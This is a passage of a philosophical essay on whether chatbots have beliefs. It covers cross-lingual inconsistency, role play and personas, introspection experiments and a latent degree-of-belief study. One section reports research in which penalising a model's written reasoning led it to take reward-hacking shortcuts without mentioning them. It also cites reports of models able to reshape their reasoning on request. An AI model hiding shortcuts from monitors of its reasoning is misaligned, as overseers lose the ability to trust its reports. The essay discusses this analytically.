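| One belief, badly expressed | Helps only if it avoids the faulty step into the final language | The answer stays the same until the model words it in a language it handles badly |
| Separately stored beliefs | Produces the answer stored in the language used for reasoning | Answers change with the language, and facts stored in different languages are hard to combine |
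| Answers fitted to an audience | Changes little if the reader is the same | The answer suits the expected reader, whatever languages the model reasons in |
| Fragmented mind | Helps whenever the new language is a better cue, even if it is not English | An answer that the model has recalled in one language remains available in the others |

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. On widely documented facts, telling a model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, while reasoning in the original language raised it by 7. For questions in Japanese, translating through English raised accuracy from 39 to 67 per cent.

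If the models had struggled only to produce the answer in Japanese, the detour through English should not have helped so much, because they still had to finish in Japanese. Someone who thinks a model holds a single belief across languages could reply that translating an answer already written out in English is easier than converting it within a few of the model's layers. Translation can also introduce errors. When Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to route LLaMA2's questions and answers through English, accuracy fell from 71 to 54 per cent.

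Diskind and colleagues got the largest gain from a single line of reasoning, 16 points, by telling the models to consider where a fact came from and then choose a language. This helped even with questions asked in English, where accuracy rose from 67 to 76 per cent. Some facts were evidently easier to recall in a language other than English, as we would expect if the models stored facts separately for each language or needed the right cue.

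Diskind and colleagues also had models work through several languages within one response. In 99 per cent of cases, the answer stayed the same after the first change of language. Fragmentation predicts this, because an answer the model has already written remains available. We might expect more changes if each language had its own stored belief, but the model may have copied its earlier answer, so the result is only weak evidence against separate storage.

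Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested models with statements that mix languages but refer to the same things. They found that consistency depended on language family and script, and that training on mixed-language text was among the most promising remedies for inconsistency. The idea that models adapt their answers to an expected audience would not explain why script matters so much for plain facts. Because no audience wants random verdicts, it also would not explain why Llama-3B could only guess in Arabic.

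The audience explanation is more plausible for the value ratings and for Copilot's judgements about know-how, where the answers resemble views common among speakers of the language. To test it, researchers could prompt the model in English and say that the reader lives in Cairo, or prompt it in Arabic and say that the reader lives in Oslo. If the ratings changed with the reader rather than the language, the model would be adapting to its audience. A person who did this might be tactful or insincere, and we would not treat each of her answers as a separate belief.

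For facts, fragmentation fits the evidence best, although some of the errors clearly arise when a model puts an answer into words. But we could explain almost any inconsistency by adding another fragment, so we should attribute a belief to a fragment only if that belief explains more than one answer. If a model's answer in Japanese names a certain town as a capital, its other Japanese answers should also place the government there, and its plan for a visit to the parliament should lead to that town.

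Training a model to answer consistently across languages would not show that it had unified beliefs. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on facts in 12 languages. The gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to free-form answers. Another method's gains carried over better, and the model's internal processing also became less specialised by language. Those two results together are better evidence of a shared belief than matching answers on a single type of test.

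### Facts recalled in one direction

Similar failures occur within a single language. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described one they called the reversal curse. After they trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", the models could not say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

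If GPT-4 believed that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, it should also have believed that Tom Cruise is her son, since anyone who understands the words can infer one from the other. Its failure to say so could mean that it had no such belief and had only learned to continue one sentence. But people have similar trouble. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo point out that someone may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt", yet immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. That person knew the word all along but could not recall it from its ending.

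Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, so the reversal curse was never a general inability to reason backwards. Researchers have since reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions, and by using models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The famous examples are now poor tests, because people have discussed them so often that newer training data is likely to contain the facts in both orders. The problem still matters for facts that appear in only one order in an ordinary language model's training data.

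Simple rewording can also change a model's answer. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, asked models several versions of each factual question in each of six languages. Qwen3 models often answered some versions correctly and others wrongly. The version with 235 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 80 billion (41 per cent against 35), but its answers to equivalent questions were less alike. When a model's French and English answers conflict, the cause may therefore be mostly the wording rather than the language. To show that language is responsible, researchers need to find more disagreement between languages than rewording produces within each one.

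## Sincerity and the identity of the speaker

Kripke's disquotational principle covers only speakers who assent sincerely and on reflection. When Pierre says that London is not pretty, the sincerity in question is clearly his. But someone who asks whether a chatbot means what it says might be asking about the trained network, the conversation or the character it plays.

### Role play

Murray Shanahan and two co-authors give the best-known account of chatbots as role players in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). On this account, even the helpful assistant is a part that the network plays. They illustrate this with a guessing game. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and then reveals an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that also fits. It apparently never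 had a particular object in mind, although it said that it had, as a player of the game would.

Models do sometimes settle on a word in advance. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss an experiment in which Claude had to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line. Researchers found that the model represented "rabbit" before it began the line, which ended with that word. So the guessing game doesn't show that a model never has a plan when it says it does.

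An actor can leave the stage and state his own beliefs, but on Shanahan's account, the network has no voice of its own behind the characters. If role play always excluded sincerity, no chatbot could be sincere, so we have to look for sincerity within the role. The 2023 paper distinguishes a chatbot that makes things up from one that plays a deceiver, and both from one that plays an honest character with outdated information. Generating the answer many times helps to tell them apart, because invented details tend to vary while outdated facts stay the same. We could then call an answer sincere if the network is playing a character who is trying to tell the truth and the answer is stable when we sample it again. This standard doesn't mention belief, so it avoids the circularity that Stich noticed.

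Shanahan thinks that talk of beliefs is misleading for a bare network, which is completely passive, but becomes more appropriate as engineers build the network into systems that do more. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe from which people can still learn, much as they learn from scientific instruments. If Mallory is right, a chatbot is sincere only in the way a character in a novel is.

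The role-play account also has to distinguish a chatbot's ordinary answers from those it gives when a user asks it to speak as Charles Darwin. Beckmann and Butlin do this by separating roles from personas. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful Assistant is the clearest example. A role can be a shallow performance by a persona. In one study they cite, the Assistant still refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model that researchers had drawn more deeply into the part did not. In another, playing historical roles convincingly left a model's internal representations of truth largely intact. With this distinction, we can apply Kripke's condition by setting aside what the Assistant says as Darwin and keeping what it says as itself.

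### Candidates for the believer

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces "quasi-belief" so that he can discuss chatbots without first deciding whether they have minds. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that p. A blog post, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would then quasi-desire to know more about its users, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't seem to be one of degree. The post is right that we eventually have to ask which quasi-beliefs are beliefs, but we can first ask who holds them, since that question arises whether or not they are beliefs.

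One candidate for the speaker is the model itself, meaning its weights and network design. Chalmers rejects it because a believer should change during a conversation and the model doesn't, and because the model behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. He also rejects the hardware, because a company may process successive messages of one conversation in different data centres, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once. He settles on the thread, a conversation held together by its accumulated record. A thread continues even if the company switches models halfway through.

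Beckmann and Butlin argue that the believer is more likely to be one model running one conversation, which they call a virtual instance. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next and that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores vectors for every token it processes and draws on them at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the next word at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. If a different model takes over, it can't use the stored vectors and must compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead of the "rabbit" that the first model had planned. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models contains two minds. They accept, though, that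 the new model would probably recreate some states, such as those about the topic, so for many simple beliefs the report will be the same on either view.

The remaining candidate for the speaker is the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes talking to a chatbot as talking to the Assistant, roughly like a character in a story that the network generates. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the view that such characters could have minds, against Birch's view that users merely project minds onto them.

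Beckmann and Butlin offer two versions of this idea and do not choose between them. In the first, the believer is a character within a single conversation, and a new believer appears if the character changes. For example, a user who keeps asking the Assistant about its own experience can turn it into a persona that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura". In the second, the believer is whatever machinery in the model produces a given character, across every conversation where that character appears. This version works only if characters have natural boundaries, and the evidence for that is still limited. The main study of how personas are arranged inside models, by Lu and colleagues, covered 275 roles in three open models, all smaller than the leading ones.

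### One sentence and several believers

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Linden Theatre closed last week, after the model's training ended. Later she asks where to see a play, and the chatbot outputs "The Linden Theatre is closed", then suggests another theatre. In a separate conversation, another user tells the same chatbot that the Linden has just extended its season, and it recommends the Linden to him.

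If the believer is the running conversation, the output is good evidence that the conversation believes the theatre is closed, because the chatbot also used that information in its suggestion. If the believer is the model, the output is no evidence of that belief, because the weights did not change when the user mentioned the theatre, and any belief they hold about it must come from training. We could infer at most that the model tends to accept what users report. If the believer is the Assistant in all its conversations, we have to say it believes both that the theatre is closed and that it is open.

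Beckmann and Butlin consider a case like the last one. They think it is no stranger for one mind to hold different beliefs in different conversations than for a person to hold different beliefs at different times, since different experiences explain the beliefs in both cases. But when a person changes her mind, we can say what she believes now. The Assistant may hold different beliefs in different conversations at the same time, so a report of what it believes won't help us predict what it tells the next user unless we specify the conversation.

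Tying the character to one conversation removes this problem but creates another. If the Assistant drifts into the Aura persona and repeats that the theatre is closed, the conversation has kept its belief, but on the single-conversation version of the character view, a new believer has taken over an old one's belief. Beckmann and Butlin consider this a real drawback, since the new persona can still access everything stored under the old one.

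The choice of believer matters less for facts learned in training. If a model says in every conversation that Paris is the capital of France, all the candidates can share the belief. The choice matters a great deal when a model gives conflicting answers in different languages, usually in separate conversations. If each conversation is its own believer, a model that calls a claim true in English and false in Arabic has not contradicted itself, any more than two people do when they disagree. The conflict would instead show that the same weights produce believers with different opinions. Saying on this evidence that "the model" has contradictory beliefs assumes that a single believer spans the conversations.

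### Written reasoning and reflection

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which resembles the reflection that Kripke requires. Like reflection, this reasoning can help a model detect a mistake, recall a relevant fact or compare two claims that it would otherwise have made separately. Someone might therefore treat the answer as reflective assent, and the reasoning as a record of why the model gave that answer.

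Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning is a reliable record of how it did a task. Google examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the training process penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

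In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and the measure relied partly on vocabulary, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But a reader who assumed that the model had taken no shortcuts whenever it mentioned none would have been wrong more often after the training than before it.

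Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It adds that OpenAI has apparently avoided them, and that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to write that they intend to misbehave. A model may also be able to change its reasoning on request. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. How much a model's written reasoning reveals therefore depends on its training and on the prompt.

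A person can meet Kripke's condition, however, without putting any of her thoughts into words. She can reflect silently on whether London is pretty, and she meets the condition if she would stand by her answer after careful thought. We can test whether a model would do the same without assuming that its written reasoning describes how it reached its answer. If the answer stays the same when the model reasons for longer, considers objections and looks at the evidence in a different order, it is more like considered assent than an answer that any of these would change. We could also change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the model may still have considered the question in its internal processing, but it didn't do so in the text.

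### How people know what they think

If a chatbot's sincerity is in doubt, it may seem natural to ask it what it means. People can usually answer that question about themselves with authority, which is puzzling if externalism is true. A speaker on Earth can't tell water from Putnam's XYZ. If the difference between the two liquids helps determine what she thinks, it seems she would have to study chemistry to learn her own thoughts.

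Burge answered this in the 1980s by considering judgements such as "I am thinking that water is wet." To make this judgement, a person has to think that water is wet, so the judgement is true whenever she makes it. Like the arthritis patient's report of his own belief, her judgement takes its content from the thought it is about. She doesn't need to rule out XYZ, just as someone can see that there is a cup on the table without first proving that she isn't dreaming. Paul Boghossian objected by imagining a woman who unknowingly travels back and forth between the two planets, staying long enough each time for her thoughts to change. Asked later what she was thinking on a particular day, she couldn't say whether it was about water or XYZ, though she seems to have forgotten nothing. If he is right, Burge's account explains how she knows a thought while she is having it, but does little to explain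 how she could compare it with others.

Davidson argued that a listener has to work out what a speaker means from evidence about when she uses her words, but that the speaker does not interpret herself in this way. Her words get their meaning largely from how she regularly uses them, so she can't be wrong about their meaning in general, although she can make particular mistakes. She can say that her sentence "London is pretty" is true if and only if London is pretty, and she will normally be right. Davidson thought that listeners must presume that she knows what she means, because otherwise they would have nothing to interpret.

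Both accounts explain how someone who has thoughts can know them, but not how we could find out whether a system has any. The two models with identical weights, one in a community where "arthritis" covers only joints and the other in a community where it covers more, can both output "By 'arthritis' I mean arthritis." If their words have meaning, both sentences are true, but "arthritis" refers to a different ailment in each. A user who did not already know which community she was in could not tell from the sentence.

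A fuller explanation has a different weakness because it also has to be interpreted. If a model outputs "By 'arthritis' I mean a disease of the joints", we have to ask what "joints" means in its output, and whether the model applies "arthritis" as the explanation suggests. The models in the potemkin experiments often defined a term correctly and then gave answers that did not fit the definition. A person's explanation also has to be interpreted, but we start with good reason to think that she has beliefs and that her explanation comes from them. A model's explanation can still be useful when we have independent evidence about the other words in it. For example, if a model outputs "Words rhyme when they end in the same letters" and then pairs "cough" with "through", its use of "rhyme" supports its explanation.

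### Evidence that models can introspect

A model can also describe itself by repeating what people say about themselves. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones and carried the 1, which is how people learn to add in school but a poor description of what the model had done.

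To count as introspection, a report should depend on the internal state it describes, not only on text that any reader could see. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the most effective strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it rarely reported an injection when there was none. This is good evidence that models of that generation could sometimes report an internal state, though they failed to do so in most trials.

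In another experiment that bears on sincerity, Lindsey put a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. So the model did not rely on the transcript alone to judge whether a word was its own. But the experiment also led it to claim as its own, in a sense sincerely, a word that Lindsey had chosen.

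Beckmann and Butlin found a similar dependence when a model reports who it is. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona and asked it ten times, "who are you?" It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. Without changing the text, they then shifted some of the vectors stored from the model's own earlier replies by about 15 per cent towards the Assistant, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. On 12 other questions, on topics such as experience and safety, its average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale where 9 is fully Aura. Beckmann and Butlin call these results, which come from a single model, preliminary. The edit may also have changed which character was speaking without giving that character any insight into its own workings, just as a drug can make someone talk cheerfully without her noticing its effect.

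Better introspection would not remove the need to look outside the model. The two models in the arthritis communities have the same weights, so they would pass or fail Lindsey's test in the same trials and name the injected concept with the same word. If that word was "arthritis", an externalist would say that they had reported different concepts.

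## Beliefs attributed from patterns of behaviour

We judge what people believe from what they say about their own minds, but also from what they do, what they bet on, what surprises them and what else they say. Several philosophers think this wider pattern is more than evidence. They hold that someone whose behaviour fits a belief closely enough has that belief, however her brain produces the behaviour.

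### Working out meaning and belief together

Davidson asked how we could interpret a speaker if we knew nothing about her language. We could observe which sentences she accepts and in what circumstances. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes, and we would know neither. The same problem can arise between speakers of English. Suppose a visitor says "There goes another trolleybus" whenever a tram passes. She may wrongly believe that these vehicles run on tyres, as trolleybuses do, or she may use "trolleybus" to mean a tram. If she also complains that the trolleybuses squeal on their rails, the second interpretation makes better sense of what she says.

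Davidson concluded that an interpreter must work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, and can do so only by presuming that the speaker is largely rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this presumption, the principle of charity, into coherence, meaning that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and correspondence, meaning that they mostly fit the world around her. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Davidson's view that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions whether philosophers should start from the interpreter's position. People may have beliefs that an interpreter cannot discover.

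The principle of charity is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a person. An interpreter has plenty of the chatbot's sentences and can presume that they cohere, but she can't watch it react to things around it, such as a passing tram. Unless it has a camera or some other instrument, it responds only to text, which she also has to interpret.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, we expect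 a chess computer not to take our knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense. He still regards belief as objective, since this strategy works on some systems and not on others.

Dennett's first rule for attributing beliefs is to credit a system with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs, such as the belief that a clever and honest friend said so. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said they weren't, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks we would need to hear more before accepting that the man had really believed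 rabbits were birds.

If a language model's training text counts as its experience, the first rule attributes too many beliefs, because models often fail to recall facts that their training text contained. Dennett's treatment of false belief is more useful. When a model repeats a popular misconception, the pages it learned from explain the error. An invented book title that changes every time we ask has no such history and doesn't help us predict anything else in the model's output, so we have little reason to call it a false belief.

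Dennett accepts that the strategy works, in a modest way, even on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" to exclude such cases. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat's behaviour has one simple mechanical explanation, so beliefs aren't needed to unify it. Token prediction doesn't rule out beliefs in language models in the same way, because it is equally involved in everything a model outputs and so can't explain what unites the outputs that would fit one particular belief, such as that gate 12 has closed.

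Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to ChatGPT. On their definition, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. This leaves open how good the predictions must be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out that a model whose internal states have content could still fail this test, because its behaviour might be too disorganised for beliefs and desires to explain.

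The definition also involves attributing beliefs and desires together, and models' desires are hard to identify. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, discusses experiments in which models say which of two outcomes they prefer, such as different numbers of lives saved. It then describes tests that gave models opportunities to achieve the outcomes they had said they preferred, and measured the quality of their work. The quality changed when models were urged to try hard, given a role or prompted to see the task as harmful, but not when their preferred outcome was at stake. If a model's stated preferences don't guide what it does, we can't rely on them to work out what it believes.

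### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists also look to behaviour, but they define belief without mentioning an interpreter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which someone believes something if she is disposed to do what would generally get her what she wants if this belief and her others were true. They argue that some software agents built around language models already meet this condition. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a written record of its observations and goals, and used a language model to plan its day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Without that goal, little would connect these conversations.

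Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a broader dispositionalism, on which having a belief consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, much as being an extravert does. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and feel revolted. On this view, an alien with a completely different kind of brain would share the belief if it reacted in all these ways. Schwitzgebel calls the view superficialism because deeper facts, such as how the brain stores information, matter only because they support the dispositions.

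Some of these dispositions concern conscious experience, so on Schwitzgebel's view a system without consciousness could at best be an in-between case of a believer. To discuss machines without first settling whether they are conscious, he introduces "belief\*", which leaves out conscious experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often mentions it when relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless the model receives contrary evidence. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions imprecise because our standards for attributing beliefs to people are imprecise too.

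The models Schwitzgebel tried in early 2025 often fell short. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes ranked eggs above waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. He thought models might already believe\* widely known facts, and he expected the situation to change quickly.

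His conditions require more than a single act of assent, because the answer to one question has to be reflected in the answers to others. They also allow partial cases, which suits models that know a fact in one language and not in another. But he recommends attributing a belief\* whenever that is good enough for the purpose at hand. A user who wants a quick answer and an engineer checking a medical system could then reasonably disagree about whether the same model believes\* something.

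### Whether a belief must aim at the truth

*Are language models rational?* gives a reason to doubt that a pattern of behaviour is enough for belief. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is. If she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her a more confident cook. Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, and that a state to which this standard doesn't apply is not a belief.

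They argue that pre-training does not supply this standard. It trains a model to match the probabilities of the next token in the training text. A simple but inaccurate internal picture of the world might achieve this better than an accurate one, and it would then be doing what it was supposed to do. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that only has to match it need not be consistent. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, and connecting a model to a camera or choosing its training text for accuracy might change it too. Once a model's states are supposed to be true, they are also supposed to be consistent, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

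This argument is strongest for base models. Its implications for chatbots depend on what post-training rewards, and Hofweber and his co-authors acknowledge that human raters may reward what they believe rather than what is true. Even so, their view conflicts with interpretationism. Suppose two teams train models on the same text and end up with the same weights. One team chose the text because it was true, while the other chose it for its style, and it happened to be true. Hofweber and his co-authors say this difference matters, so only the first model might have beliefs. An interpretationist must treat the two models alike, because they behave alike. If we attribute beliefs in order to predict what a system will do, the interpretationist is right to ignore why a team chose its text. But an interpretationist still has to explain why a false belief is a mistake, and predictive success alone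 doesn't explain that.

Hofweber and his co-authors also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. They ask, "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. If a model gives 60 per cent to forms of "yes", 20 per cent to forms of "no" and the rest to evasions, its degree of belief is 60 divided by 80, or 0.75. They note that the method would fail for a model that had learned to lie. The method also relies on the answer to one question, so it can't show whether the same degree of belief guides anything else the model does.

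### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested this in September 2026. For each of their 500 kidney patients, they asked a model for the probability of chronic kidney disease in three forms: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. They also asked for 13 yes-or-no decisions. One was whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 were four decision problems, each presented in three ways. For one problem, they in one version told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. In another, they told it that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person. In the third, they offered a bet that would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. In all three, the right answer is yes if the probability is more than one in three. Because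 these prompts state what is at stake, the experimenters can infer the model's beliefs without first working out its preferences.

They asked the same kinds of question about 500 situations in the game Werewolf, where players try to identify a secret werewolf among them, and 500 comparisons from social science experiments. In Werewolf, the model had to judge whether a particular player was a werewolf, and in the comparisons, which of two groups of people would have the higher average result.

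Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1, which influences all 16 answers. For the yes-or-no decisions, they used this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so it is zero at 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below. In the formula, the log odds of a "yes" rise in a straight line with the log odds of *z*. Each prompt has its own *α* and *β*, which are the same for every patient. Together they determine the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and *β* also determines how sharply it switches. Suppose that for one bet this value is 0.25 and *β* is 2. The model would then accept the bet 10 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when it is 0.25, and 90 per cent of the time when it is 0.5. To fix the scale, Smolin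 and Wilder assumed that when they asked for a numerical probability, the answers would average *z*.

They required *β* to be positive, so a higher degree of belief can only make "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would show nothing. They also tried adding a second hidden number and replacing the straight line with a more flexible one, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

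To test the formula, they inferred *z* for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, ranking accuracy was 80 to 95 per cent, as mentioned above, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. They were more likely to say yes when *z* was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

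The formula also predicted answers to kinds of question it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted answers to the third, then did the same with the three subject areas. For the most capable models, it ranked the new answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, even when both the presentation and the subject were new. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. This is the best evidence in the study that *z* is more than a summary of answers already seen.

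The strongest models also followed the instructions most closely. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in most detail, GPT-5.6 Terra switched from no to yes near the probability that the prompt called for, however the prompt presented the decision. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B switched at different points for equivalent decisions. Models often needed more confidence to accept a bet, which might reflect caution about betting rather than a change of belief. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A direct question was therefore a good measure of their degree of belief, but the researchers needed the other answers to show this.

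The study also checked whether *z*, a model's supposed degree of belief, left out anything important. If a model's decisions revealed more about who was ill than *z* did, the model would be using information that *z* did not contain. For the most capable models, the amount of such information was small, less than 5 per cent on the study's relative scale.

In a separate experiment, they tested whether degrees of belief change as a model reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each subject area, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. They then asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers given after the same piece usually predicted each other better than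 they predicted answers given after a different piece. But predictions across different pieces were still better than chance, so much of what guided the answers was common to all the pieces. Different runs of one model can therefore reach different degrees of belief about the same case, which matters when deciding what counts as the believer.

These results are strong evidence that, in the most capable models, something stable guides many different outputs. They don't show that the models meet Schwitzgebel's conditions in general, because each question concerned one uncertain event with two possible outcomes, and the model didn't have to act on its answer later. A much simpler system, such as a program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from her age and weight and compares it with whatever threshold we enter, would fit the formula perfectly. Dennett could reply that a believer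 must be predictable in many areas of life, while this program is predictable in only one. The language models did well in three unrelated areas, which is more than the program but still far fewer than we expect of a person.

### What the number is about

Smolin and Wilder interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief that a patient has chronic kidney disease. But they fitted the formula using only the model's answers, and it contains no term for the disease. Their interpretation comes from the English wording of the prompts. If the words in a prompt meant something slightly different to the model, *z* could predict its answers just as well but measure a different belief.

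W. V. Quine used a similar problem to argue that meaning is indeterminate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his example of a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and finds that the speaker accepts the sentence when a rabbit is present and rejects it when she points to an owl. A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", which passes the same tests because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The translators could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but they would first have to translate the words for "same", and each could adjust that translation to protect their guess. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not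 merely that the fact is hard to discover.

Even if we reject that conclusion, we may still have trouble saying what *z* is about. Suppose we repeat the experiment with 500 patients who have complaints such as swollen knuckles, stiff ankles and headaches, but none in the thigh. We ask a model how likely each patient is to have arthritis, whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and whether to accept various bets. Its answers fit the formula very well, with a *z* of 0.9 for a woman with swollen knuckles and 0.02 for a man with a headache.

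*z* could be the model's confidence that the patient has arthritis, or its confidence that the patient has tharthritis, a wider class that also includes an ailment of the thigh. Suppose we chose the patients so that each is exactly as likely to have arthritis as tharthritis. Both hypotheses would then predict the same 16 answers for every patient, 8,000 in all. New ways of presenting the decisions would not distinguish the hypotheses, since a bet on arthritis and a bet on tharthritis would pay out for the same people. The formula could fit the answers perfectly, and we still would not know which of the two the model believes the patients have.

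We could next add a patient with an inflamed thigh. If the model's answers give him a *z* of 0.02, the second hypothesis looks wrong. If they give him 0.8, the model may believe correctly that he has tharthritis, which it calls "arthritis", or, like Burge's patient, it may believe falsely that he has arthritis. Davidson's principle of charity favours the tharthritis explanation, because it makes the belief true. Burge would favour the false belief if the model's word "arthritis" has its ordinary public meaning. We could look for the kind of history that Dennett expects of a false belief, such as web pages in the training text that wrongly describe arthritis of the thigh. Finding them would support the false-belief explanation, though someone could still say that the model had learned an unusual meaning from those pages.

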